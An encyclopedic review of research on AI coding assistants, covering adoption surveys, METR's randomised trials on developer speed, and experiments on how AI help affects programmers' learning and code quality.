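# Downsides of AI coding assistants: effects on code quality, engineers' skills and the pace of AI progress

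## AI coding tools and the three concerns about them

AI coding assistants are programs that help people write software. They run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to generate text and code from enormous amounts of both. The simplest assistants finish the line a programmer is typing, while the most independent ones turn a short request into a finished change across many files. Most professional developers now use them, and the companies that build the models use them most heavily. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code in January 2026. People disagree about how this affects the software, the engineers and the pace of AI research.

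### How software gets made

Writing code is one of several steps in producing software, and often not the longest. Suppose an online shop wants to accept gift cards. An engineer works out what should happen when a card covers half the bill, writes the code and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the software gives the right answer in known cases. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shop's shared code (its codebase). In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions and may send it back. Once the colleague approves, the engineer merges the change into the codebase, and the company releases the new version to customers. Somebody then has to keep the code working as tax rules and payment providers change, sometimes for decades and long after the engineer has left.

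Code that passes every test on its first day can still cause problems over those years. Suppose the engineer copied the shop's discount calculation into the gift-card file because that was quicker than sharing one version. Customers notice nothing at first. Two years later, someone corrects one copy but misses the other, and the shop starts charging the wrong price. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts like this, which save time now but create extra work later. Maintainability is a broader term for how easily another engineer can understand, correct and extend the code.

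Neither has an agreed unit, so researchers count stand-ins such as duplicated lines, warnings from automatic checkers, and churn, which is code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after adding it. Churn is hard to interpret because a team that throws away a week's code may be replacing a bad tool's output or trying out several designs now that each one takes less work.

### Completion, chat and agents

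Line completion was the first form of AI coding assistance to catch on. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, previewed its Copilot tool in June 2021 and made it generally available a year later. Copilot suggested the next few lines, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. Chat became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers could describe a problem in ordinary English, get back code with an explanation, and paste the code into their project.

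With both completion and chat, the programmer still had to put the code in place and run it. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, checked the history against the original announcements and note that none of the popular assistants of mid-2023 could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted. Coding agents can do all three. Two early agents, Devin and SWE-agent, appeared in March 2024, and mass-market versions, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, followed between November 2024 and May 2025.

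An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools, in the definition that Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, use. The loop works like this:

1. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools it can use.
2. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests.
3. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission.
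4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

An agent asked to add a feature might search the codebase for the relevant files, then edit them until the program compiles and the tests pass. It can then open a pull request itself.

This changes the human's work. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. Anthropic was studying its own product. It also excluded sessions that ran without a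 person present, so the human share of decisions across all use is probably lower.

### How many developers use them

Coding agents became routine in under two years. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026 used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it weights its sample to resemble the world's developers. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that only 40% of developers in an April 2026 poll said they used agents daily. A few months of growth might explain part of that gap, but differences in who answered and how the question was worded probably explain more. It seems safe to say that a large majority of developers now use agents, but the exact share who use them daily is uncertain.

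GitHub activity is consistent with this. In September 2026, more than 40% of new pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. These figures count pull requests regardless of quality.

Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and co-author labels, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026. By the end of May, their estimate was 32% to 38%. These estimates are consistent with JetBrains' much higher figure of 90%, which counts developers rather than projects, because users can switch off most of these traces and many GitHub projects are barely active.

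### Vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of working in which programmers "forget that the code even exists". The vibe coder describes what the program should do, runs the AI's code without reading it, and pastes in any error message for the AI to fix.

People soon began using the phrase for any programming with AI, which blurs a useful distinction. The developer Simon Willison holds that code a person has reviewed, tested and understood is not vibe coding, even if AI wrote every line. *Vibe Coding*, a review of 123 sources by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), adopts his distinction. Its extreme case is Peter Steinberger, a developer who later joined OpenAI and who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read their code. Most practice falls somewhere between that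 and line-by-line checking, and the same person may read a change to the payment system closely but approve a change to a button's colour with little scrutiny. Studies rarely record how closely people checked the code, although this bears directly on how the tools affect code and skill.

### Three separate claims

One concern is that AI-written code is worse than the code people would otherwise have written. Worse can mean that it has more bugs, has more security holes or is harder to maintain, and code can have one of these problems without the others. A model might introduce fewer bugs than a person would and still produce a codebase that is hard to follow.

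Another concern is the effect on engineers' skills. Engineers may fail to learn things they would have learned by doing the work themselves, as when a student never tracks down a bug unaided. This is a problem of skill formation. They may also lose abilities they already had through lack of practice, which is called skill atrophy, as when an experienced engineer becomes slower at finding bugs.

The remaining claim is that more code does not bring matching progress. Progress means working products that people want for an ordinary company, while for an AI lab it means better models and, in the longer term, transformative AI, which could change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models could help build the next, and progress might speed up a great deal. But writing code is only part of that work.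 Researchers also choose which experiments to run, find the computing power to run them and decide which results to believe. If they spend most of their week waiting for experiments to finish, doubling the amount of code they write will not double their progress.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Agents might write excellent code while engineers slowly forget how to check it. Code might get worse without slowing research much, since researchers write a lot of code for a single experiment and then throw it away. A shortage of chips could hold back progress even if code quality and engineers' skills didn't decline. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for another, though one problem can make another worse. For example, engineers who have lost the habit of reading code closely will probably let more bad code through. Michels and colleagues find evidence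 of declining code quality and of skill atrophy. They also argue that studies of these tools seem to contradict each other partly because of confusion between the volume of output and productivity.

### How researchers measure the effects

Comparing developers who use a coding assistant with developers who don't can mislead, because enthusiasts adopt new tools first and may already be faster, or more careless, than other developers. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool to developers or tasks at random. For example, a company with 200 tasks waiting could toss a coin for each one to determine whether the developer may use AI. Because the toss is unrelated to difficulty, hard tasks fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the AI tasks then take much less time on average, the tool is the likely reason.

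Chance still affects the result, and a confidence interval shows by how much. Suppose the AI tasks took 10% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% less time to 5% more. Over many repeated trials, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect about 95% of the time. This interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't settle whether AI helped at all. With ten times as many tasks, the interval would be about a third as wide. The same 10% saving would then have a range of roughly 5% to 15%, which excludes zero. The interval accounts only for chance, however. If all 200 tasks were unusually easy, a larger trial of equally easy tasks would measure AI's effect on easy tasks more precisely, but it still wouldn't show the effect on typical ones.

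Researchers often can't run a trial because developers have already chosen their tools. They then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a similar group that did not. Suppose one team starts using an agent and its monthly bug count rises from 10 to 16. Over the same period, a similar team without the agent goes from 12 to 15, perhaps because both teams were rushing towards a release. The first team's count rose by 6 and the second's by 3, so researchers would attribute the extra 3 bugs a month to the agent. This estimate is valid only if both teams' bug counts would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

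That assumption can fail in ways that more data will not fix. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with those who adopted it later. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an earlier average of 0.9. The agent may not have caused this increase, because a developer who has just decided to build an app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason. The project would then explain both the new language and the new tool. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations and do not claim a settled causal effect.

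### Why every result needs a date

All of this evidence ages quickly. In late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported problems in real software projects, according to Quispe and Xu. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people have checked, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline within a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers' habits change almost as fast. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Michels and colleagues estimate that since June 2024 no model has remained developers' usual choice for more than about six months. A careful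 trial can easily take longer than that from recruitment to publication.

Copilot completed lines of code in 2021, and *Agentic Education* (2026) describes a mode in which it now edits several files and runs commands on its own. Two studies of "Copilot" a few years apart may therefore have tested quite different tools.

Older studies can overstate or understate the current problems with AI coding tools. Newer models no longer make many of the mistakes that researchers found in 2023, but they write far more code per request. If people read less of it, problems may appear that studies of line completion could not have found. Results about human learning may stay valid longer than results about bugs, because a student who skips an exercise misses the practice whichever model did the work. A finding such as "20% more bugs" is of little use without the month of the test, the model and the type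 of tool (completion, chat or agent).

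## Randomised trials of how fast developers work with AI

A widely cited trial from 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers slower. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June, before most developers used coding agents. Earlier trials at Microsoft, Google and other companies had found gains. When METR repeated its experiment later in 2025, the estimates moved from a slowdown towards a gain, but METR doesn't trust them because of problems that affect any trial of a tool people dislike giving up.

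### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR offered them. Every task followed the same steps:

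1. The developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. If so, any tool was acceptable, including none. If not, all generative AI was off limits.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request.
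5. Another developer usually reviewed it. The first developer made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the time spent before and after review.

Each task was defined before a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI, which avoids a problem with studies that count output. A developer with AI might write longer code or split one change into three pull requests, raising the count without doing more useful work. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

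METR expressed the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time, and +100% that AI doubled it. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages gave +34%, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

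log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything the forecast missed. The coefficient β measures the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast, and exp(β) − 1 expresses that effect as a percentage. The estimate was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with AI allowed. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, just excluding zero.

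Before starting, the developers had forecast the opposite, that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Yet the developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

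Self-reported times can be unreliable, so METR checked them against the screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by self-report and 25% by the recordings. The recordings also showed little cheating, with three cases of AI use across the 54 tasks where it was not allowed. The narrow sample is harder to fix. All 16 people were experts working on small, well-defined tasks in code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues say they do not claim to represent most software work.

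### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other nine. They caution that 246 tasks are too few to analyse by subgroup with much confidence.

Overconfidence in AI probably contributed to the slowdown. Nobody had to use AI, but developers who believed it was saving them a fifth of their time had no reason to stop.

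The developers also had unusually little to gain from AI. A maintainer who already knows how to fix a problem gets less from a suggestion and still has to read it. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert, and it seemed most useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change) estimated that AI had saved three hours.

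The models struggled with the size of the projects and with knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay for compatibility, for reasons that weren't available to the model. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often spent time reading and testing the ones they rejected. More than half of developers (56%) said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. In the recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also had to write prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

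Lack of practice with Cursor is another possible cause of the slowdown, though the evidence for it is thin. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI. Long practice may have helped, but Becker and colleagues point out that it might also make a developer worse at working without AI, which would inflate the measured gain.

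One of the 16 developers, who has maintained jsdom since 2012, has published an account of the work. jsdom is a browser engine of about a million lines, written in JavaScript. The developer spent 31 hours on 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025, with AI available for nine of them. Cursor's agent did not follow the conventions in neighbouring test files and got stuck in loops over trivial formatting errors. Google's Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the relevant web standard. A performance problem that the developer had expected to solve in 30 minutes took more than four hours.

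The maintainer warns against reading much into any single task, because estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with and without AI. The comparison of how the work felt is more informative. Getting the agent to write a batch of repetitive tests felt like playing a game and was more fun than typing them out, but the maintainer didn't think it was faster. Without AI, the only option was to sit down and code.

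### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the picture. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that the method no longer gave a reliable answer. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) gives these estimates alongside the earlier one:

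| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | +19% (slower) | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% (faster) | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% (faster) | −15% to +9% |

METR's wording for the second row, "a speedup of -18%", means an estimated 18% less time per task, though some readers have taken it to mean a slowdown. That saving would let a developer finish about 22% more tasks in a day. METR uses the same scale as in 2025, on which a minus sign stands for less time, and introduces the figures as some evidence of a speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that made the opposite mistake and presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect even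 without any other problem.

The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because random assignment would have taken AI away for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in just 2 hours but that might take 20 hours by hand.

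Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and the other two take 20, so the average falls to 80 minutes, a saving of 20%. But the developer dreads doing those two by hand and never submits them to the trial. Only the other eight are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and the measured saving is 5%.

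Unfinished work probably biased the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If people abandoned the hard ones, the remaining no-AI tasks were unusually easy, which made AI look worse by comparison. Other problems could have biased the estimate in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI.

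METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup from AI, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of that change. An increase is plausible because the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most.

The size of the bias is harder to judge, since the 2025 trial had shown how wrong such expectations could be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's public data to examine how the effect varied. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore had some predictive value, though far less than the developers supposed. The largest estimated saving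 for any one developer was 25%.

TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, aiming for a larger contrast, and did not calculate the uncertainty in its results, so the 12% may be too high. TFD also assumed, as a test, that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the overall time saving to about 20%. This kind of adjustment cannot recover the effect on tasks that AI shortens from, say, 20 hours to two, because developers kept those tasks out of the data.

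Some of this selection already occurred in the 2025 trial. One participant, who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, recalls holding back tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial's 19% figure may therefore overstate how much AI slowed that developer's ordinary work, and perhaps other people's.

METR is considering other designs. Assigning each developer to either AI or no AI would stop them from picking tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the estimate would be noisier. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice entirely, but the work would be much less realistic.

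### Earlier trials at companies

Most of the earlier trials tested simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large anonymous company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers a tool that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

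Thomas (2026) notes in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a German-language review of the evidence, that only Microsoft's result was clearly larger than its uncertainty, and that the tool was the 2022 and 2023 version of GitHub Copilot. The experiments also counted pull requests, so smaller pull requests could account for some of the gain. Still, the result doesn't contradict METR's, because developers who were newer to their company gained more and METR had recruited people at the other extreme.

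Google ran its trial in the summer of 2024 with 96 of its own engineers, who all did the same C++ programming task. According to Thomas, those with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114. That is 16% less time, but the figure usually quoted is 21%, presumably because Google's researchers adjusted for differences between the engineers. They described their confidence interval as large and warned against applying a result from one laboratory task to everyday work. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code gained more, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, which is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps less practised developers.

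### Felt and measured speed

Like METR's developers, those in a three-week trial described by Thomas reported a benefit that the measurements did not show. The trial involved 106 developers at a large software company, some of them new to Copilot and some without access to it. The number of code changes, the number of pull requests and the time spent did not change measurably, yet 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. Those answers could still be accurate, because three weeks is short and a developer can enjoy work more without doing it faster, but they would be a poor guide to speed.

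Part of the gap may arise because developers mistake easier work for faster work. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that developers did more work on each task when they used AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour that the work was forecast to take, but the sample was so small that the difference could plausibly be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily more useful. If this explanation were right, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should also have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

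A developer's sense of how much AI speeds them up is therefore weak evidence of the actual speedup, even when it comes from long experience. It still has some use for choosing between tasks, as the forecasts in METR's second trial suggest.

### Coding agents since the 2025 trial

The 2025 trial measured a slowdown with models that are now nearly two years old. Some causes of the slowdown depended on how good those models were, especially the low share of suggestions that developers could accept. Becker and colleagues wrote that more reliable systems might speed up the same developers on the same projects. Other causes came from the setting and may last longer. For example, an expert in a familiar codebase will still know things that nobody has written down.

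How developers work with AI has also changed. Quispe and Xu class every productivity study they reviewed as a test of code completion or chat. METR's 2025 trial only partly fits that description, because developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI. But they mostly handled one task at a time. The trial did not test the approach that the jsdom maintainer later judged better, which was to write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks, run nine agents in parallel and review each one's code while the others worked.

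In August 2026, a much larger experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work without AI, with a weaker set of models or with a stronger one. Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests graded their code. The trial's registry entry gives the design but no results. The researchers excluded any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt from the written assignment alone, so the trial will probably understate how much AI helps with routine work. It will also measure how much people get right in a fixed time on code unfamiliar to all of them, which is nearly the opposite of METR's setting.

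A smaller study, *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, had 20 experienced Copilot users work on realistic tasks with Copilot and with OpenHands, a coding agent, in random order. Because it compared two AI tools with each other, it cannot show whether either is better than working without AI.

The randomised evidence on what people finish with coding agents comes from outside software companies. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, and 25% of the control group also used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given access. Both facts would shrink any difference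 in finished work.

A non-randomised study found a similar gap between starting and finishing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several generations of coding tools and found that large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in released software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. They attribute the shortfall to the steps that still depend on people.

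## Experiments on what programmers learn when AI helps

Trials that measure how quickly developers finish a task don't measure whether they learned anything from it. Skill formation and skill atrophy each need their own experiments. To test formation, researchers give people something unfamiliar to learn, let a random half use AI, and then test everyone without it. To test atrophy, they would have to start with people who already have a skill, let a random half rely on AI for months, and check whether that half had become worse at working without it.

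Nearly all the experiments so far are about skill formation, though writers often cite them as evidence of skill atrophy. Michels and colleagues discuss the best-known trial under the heading of skill atrophy, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites it for the same purpose. But its participants were learning something new, so they had no skill in it to lose.

Some studies instead measure how well people understand a program they have just written with AI. That understanding helps them find bugs in the program. It differs from skill, because a developer can forget the details of a program and still have learned a lot from writing it.

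### Learning a new Python library

The best-known trial comes from Anthropic. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers through a crowdworking platform and paid them $150 each. All used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a database reply.

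More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, so Anthropic's description of them as mostly junior seems wrong. They were beginners with Trio, though, as the trial required.

The session took about an hour:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up task in ordinary Python, without AI.
2. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant next to their code. Both groups could read the instructions and search the web.
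3. Everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could see the participant's code and, if asked, write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin told participants that a quiz would follow, but also asked them to work as fast as they could.

People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI would have scored above the AI group's average. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 100 such trials (p = 0.010).

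Many accounts, including Anthropic's own summary, say that the AI group scored "17% lower", but the gap was 17 percentage points. The AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. Even 17 points may be slightly too high, because the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes and the group without AI in 25, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time it saved them. AI did help people finish within the time limit, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

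In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI clearly saved time, and the gap in quiz scores was larger than in the main trial. The people without AI had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. Their result on speed therefore depends partly on how much help the instructions gave, and it doesn't show that AI never saves time on unfamiliar work.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra practice that people without AI had at fixing errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misusing Trio, for example by calling a function without waiting for its result. Fixing those required an understanding of how the library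 works. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and they didn't vary the number of errors at random.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
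| AI delegation | Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
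| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are too small to show that asking for explanations protects learning, and the 86% is the average of only two people. The ten people in the other two high-scoring patterns did about as well as the people who had no AI, so there is little sign that AI improved their learning.

A bigger problem is that participants chose their own pattern of using the assistant. Only access to it was randomly assigned, so the overall gap is good evidence of what AI did to learning in this setting, but the differences between patterns may partly reflect what participants already knew. Of the 26 people in the AI group, 18 had used asyncio, Python's standard library for asynchronous programming. Someone who knew asyncio might need to ask only how Trio differs from it, and would probably do well on the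 quiz either way. Someone who was lost might paste in one error message after another, run out of patience and do badly. The slowest group also had the lowest scores, as one would expect if its members found the material hardest.

Anthropic says this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of AI as causal and the contrast between patterns as descriptive. People who typed out the AI's code by hand, as is often advised, scored about the same as people who pasted it, so retyping code may not teach much.

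A proper test would randomly assign how people use AI. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a small trial that did this with 54 people learning algorithms. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a chatbot set up as a teacher, and a third had an AI system with a workbench for writing and running code. The teaching chatbot and the workbench system could not give complete solutions. In the lower of two ability tracks, scores rose by 28.4 percentage points with the workbench and by 26.0 and 21.8 points in the other groups. Each group had only 7 to 11 people per track, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

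Such trials are also limited because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, researchers can randomise the interface but not how a person thinks while using it. A student can ignore a good explanation, or think hard about code that came without one.

### Students who scored higher and remembered less

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a study at the University of New South Wales in Sydney that tested whether students could still remember their work two days later. The students, who were in or just past their first programming course, were given three short programming exercises in C. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covers 55 of the 59 students who took part.

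The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, against 69% for the others. All the students then answered ten written questions about general programming ideas and details of the solutions, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%. When students answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, and at about the same rate, so the difference must have arisen while they were working. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT.

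The ChatGPT group's shorter time on the exercises, about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the other group, may explain part of this. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for the difference, because saving time is one of the things ChatGPT does, and they say they can't separate the effects of shorter exposure and shallower thinking in their data. If exposure is the cause, a student who spent the spare eight minutes studying the finished code might lose nothing.

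The students also used ChatGPT in different ways. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. One student tried to use it as a tutor by asking for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept returning to the same points and the student ran out of time on the second exercise. Asking for hints is reasonable advice, but it works only if the model gives good hints.

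A longer trial tested learning in a subject other than programming. Barcaui, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with or without ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group remembered less.

### Courses in which AI did no harm, or helped

Across programming courses, the average effect on learning is close to zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners, most of them at universities and the rest at schools. Learners with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than those without it, with a confidence interval from −0.18 (a small harm) to +0.47 (a moderate benefit).

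The effect was +0.76 when students could use AI in the exam, but −0.06 (−0.36 to +0.24) when they could not. Students who do better with AI in the exam haven't necessarily learned more, so the result without AI is the relevant one for skill formation. It shows no clear harm or benefit from the help students had during the course. Only four of the ten studies were experiments.

This is much less worrying than the result of the Trio trial. One possible reason is that courses last for weeks. A student who learns little from one exercise has time to catch up before the exam and a good reason to do so. Shen and Tamkin's participants had only one hour, were told to hurry and had no further use for Trio.

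Other studies have found better performance without better learning. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* compared an AI tutor, unrestricted AI and no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercises, but neither gained in conceptual learning or in understanding code. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants modified existing programs with and without GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they worked faster and passed more tests, but their understanding of the code did not detectably improve. This null result does not show that Copilot harmed their understanding.

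Some results are positive. Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, studied an introductory course in which GPT-4 gave students hints when their code would not compile, meaning that the computer could not translate it into a runnable program. The hints were available only for the first half of the problems in each module. In the second half, students who had received hints did better than a control group on five of the six most common types of error.

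*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, which offered GPT-4 to some of the 5,831 students in an online coding class. Exam performance improved among students who took up the offer, but the offer reduced engagement with the class.

Evidence outside programming also suggests that a tool's design matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59), mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. The researchers compared whole classes with and without the tools, so students' own choices are less likely to explain this result than they are to explain the six patterns in the Trio trial. This result is better evidence that AI can help people learn, though it does not show which features of the tools were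 responsible.

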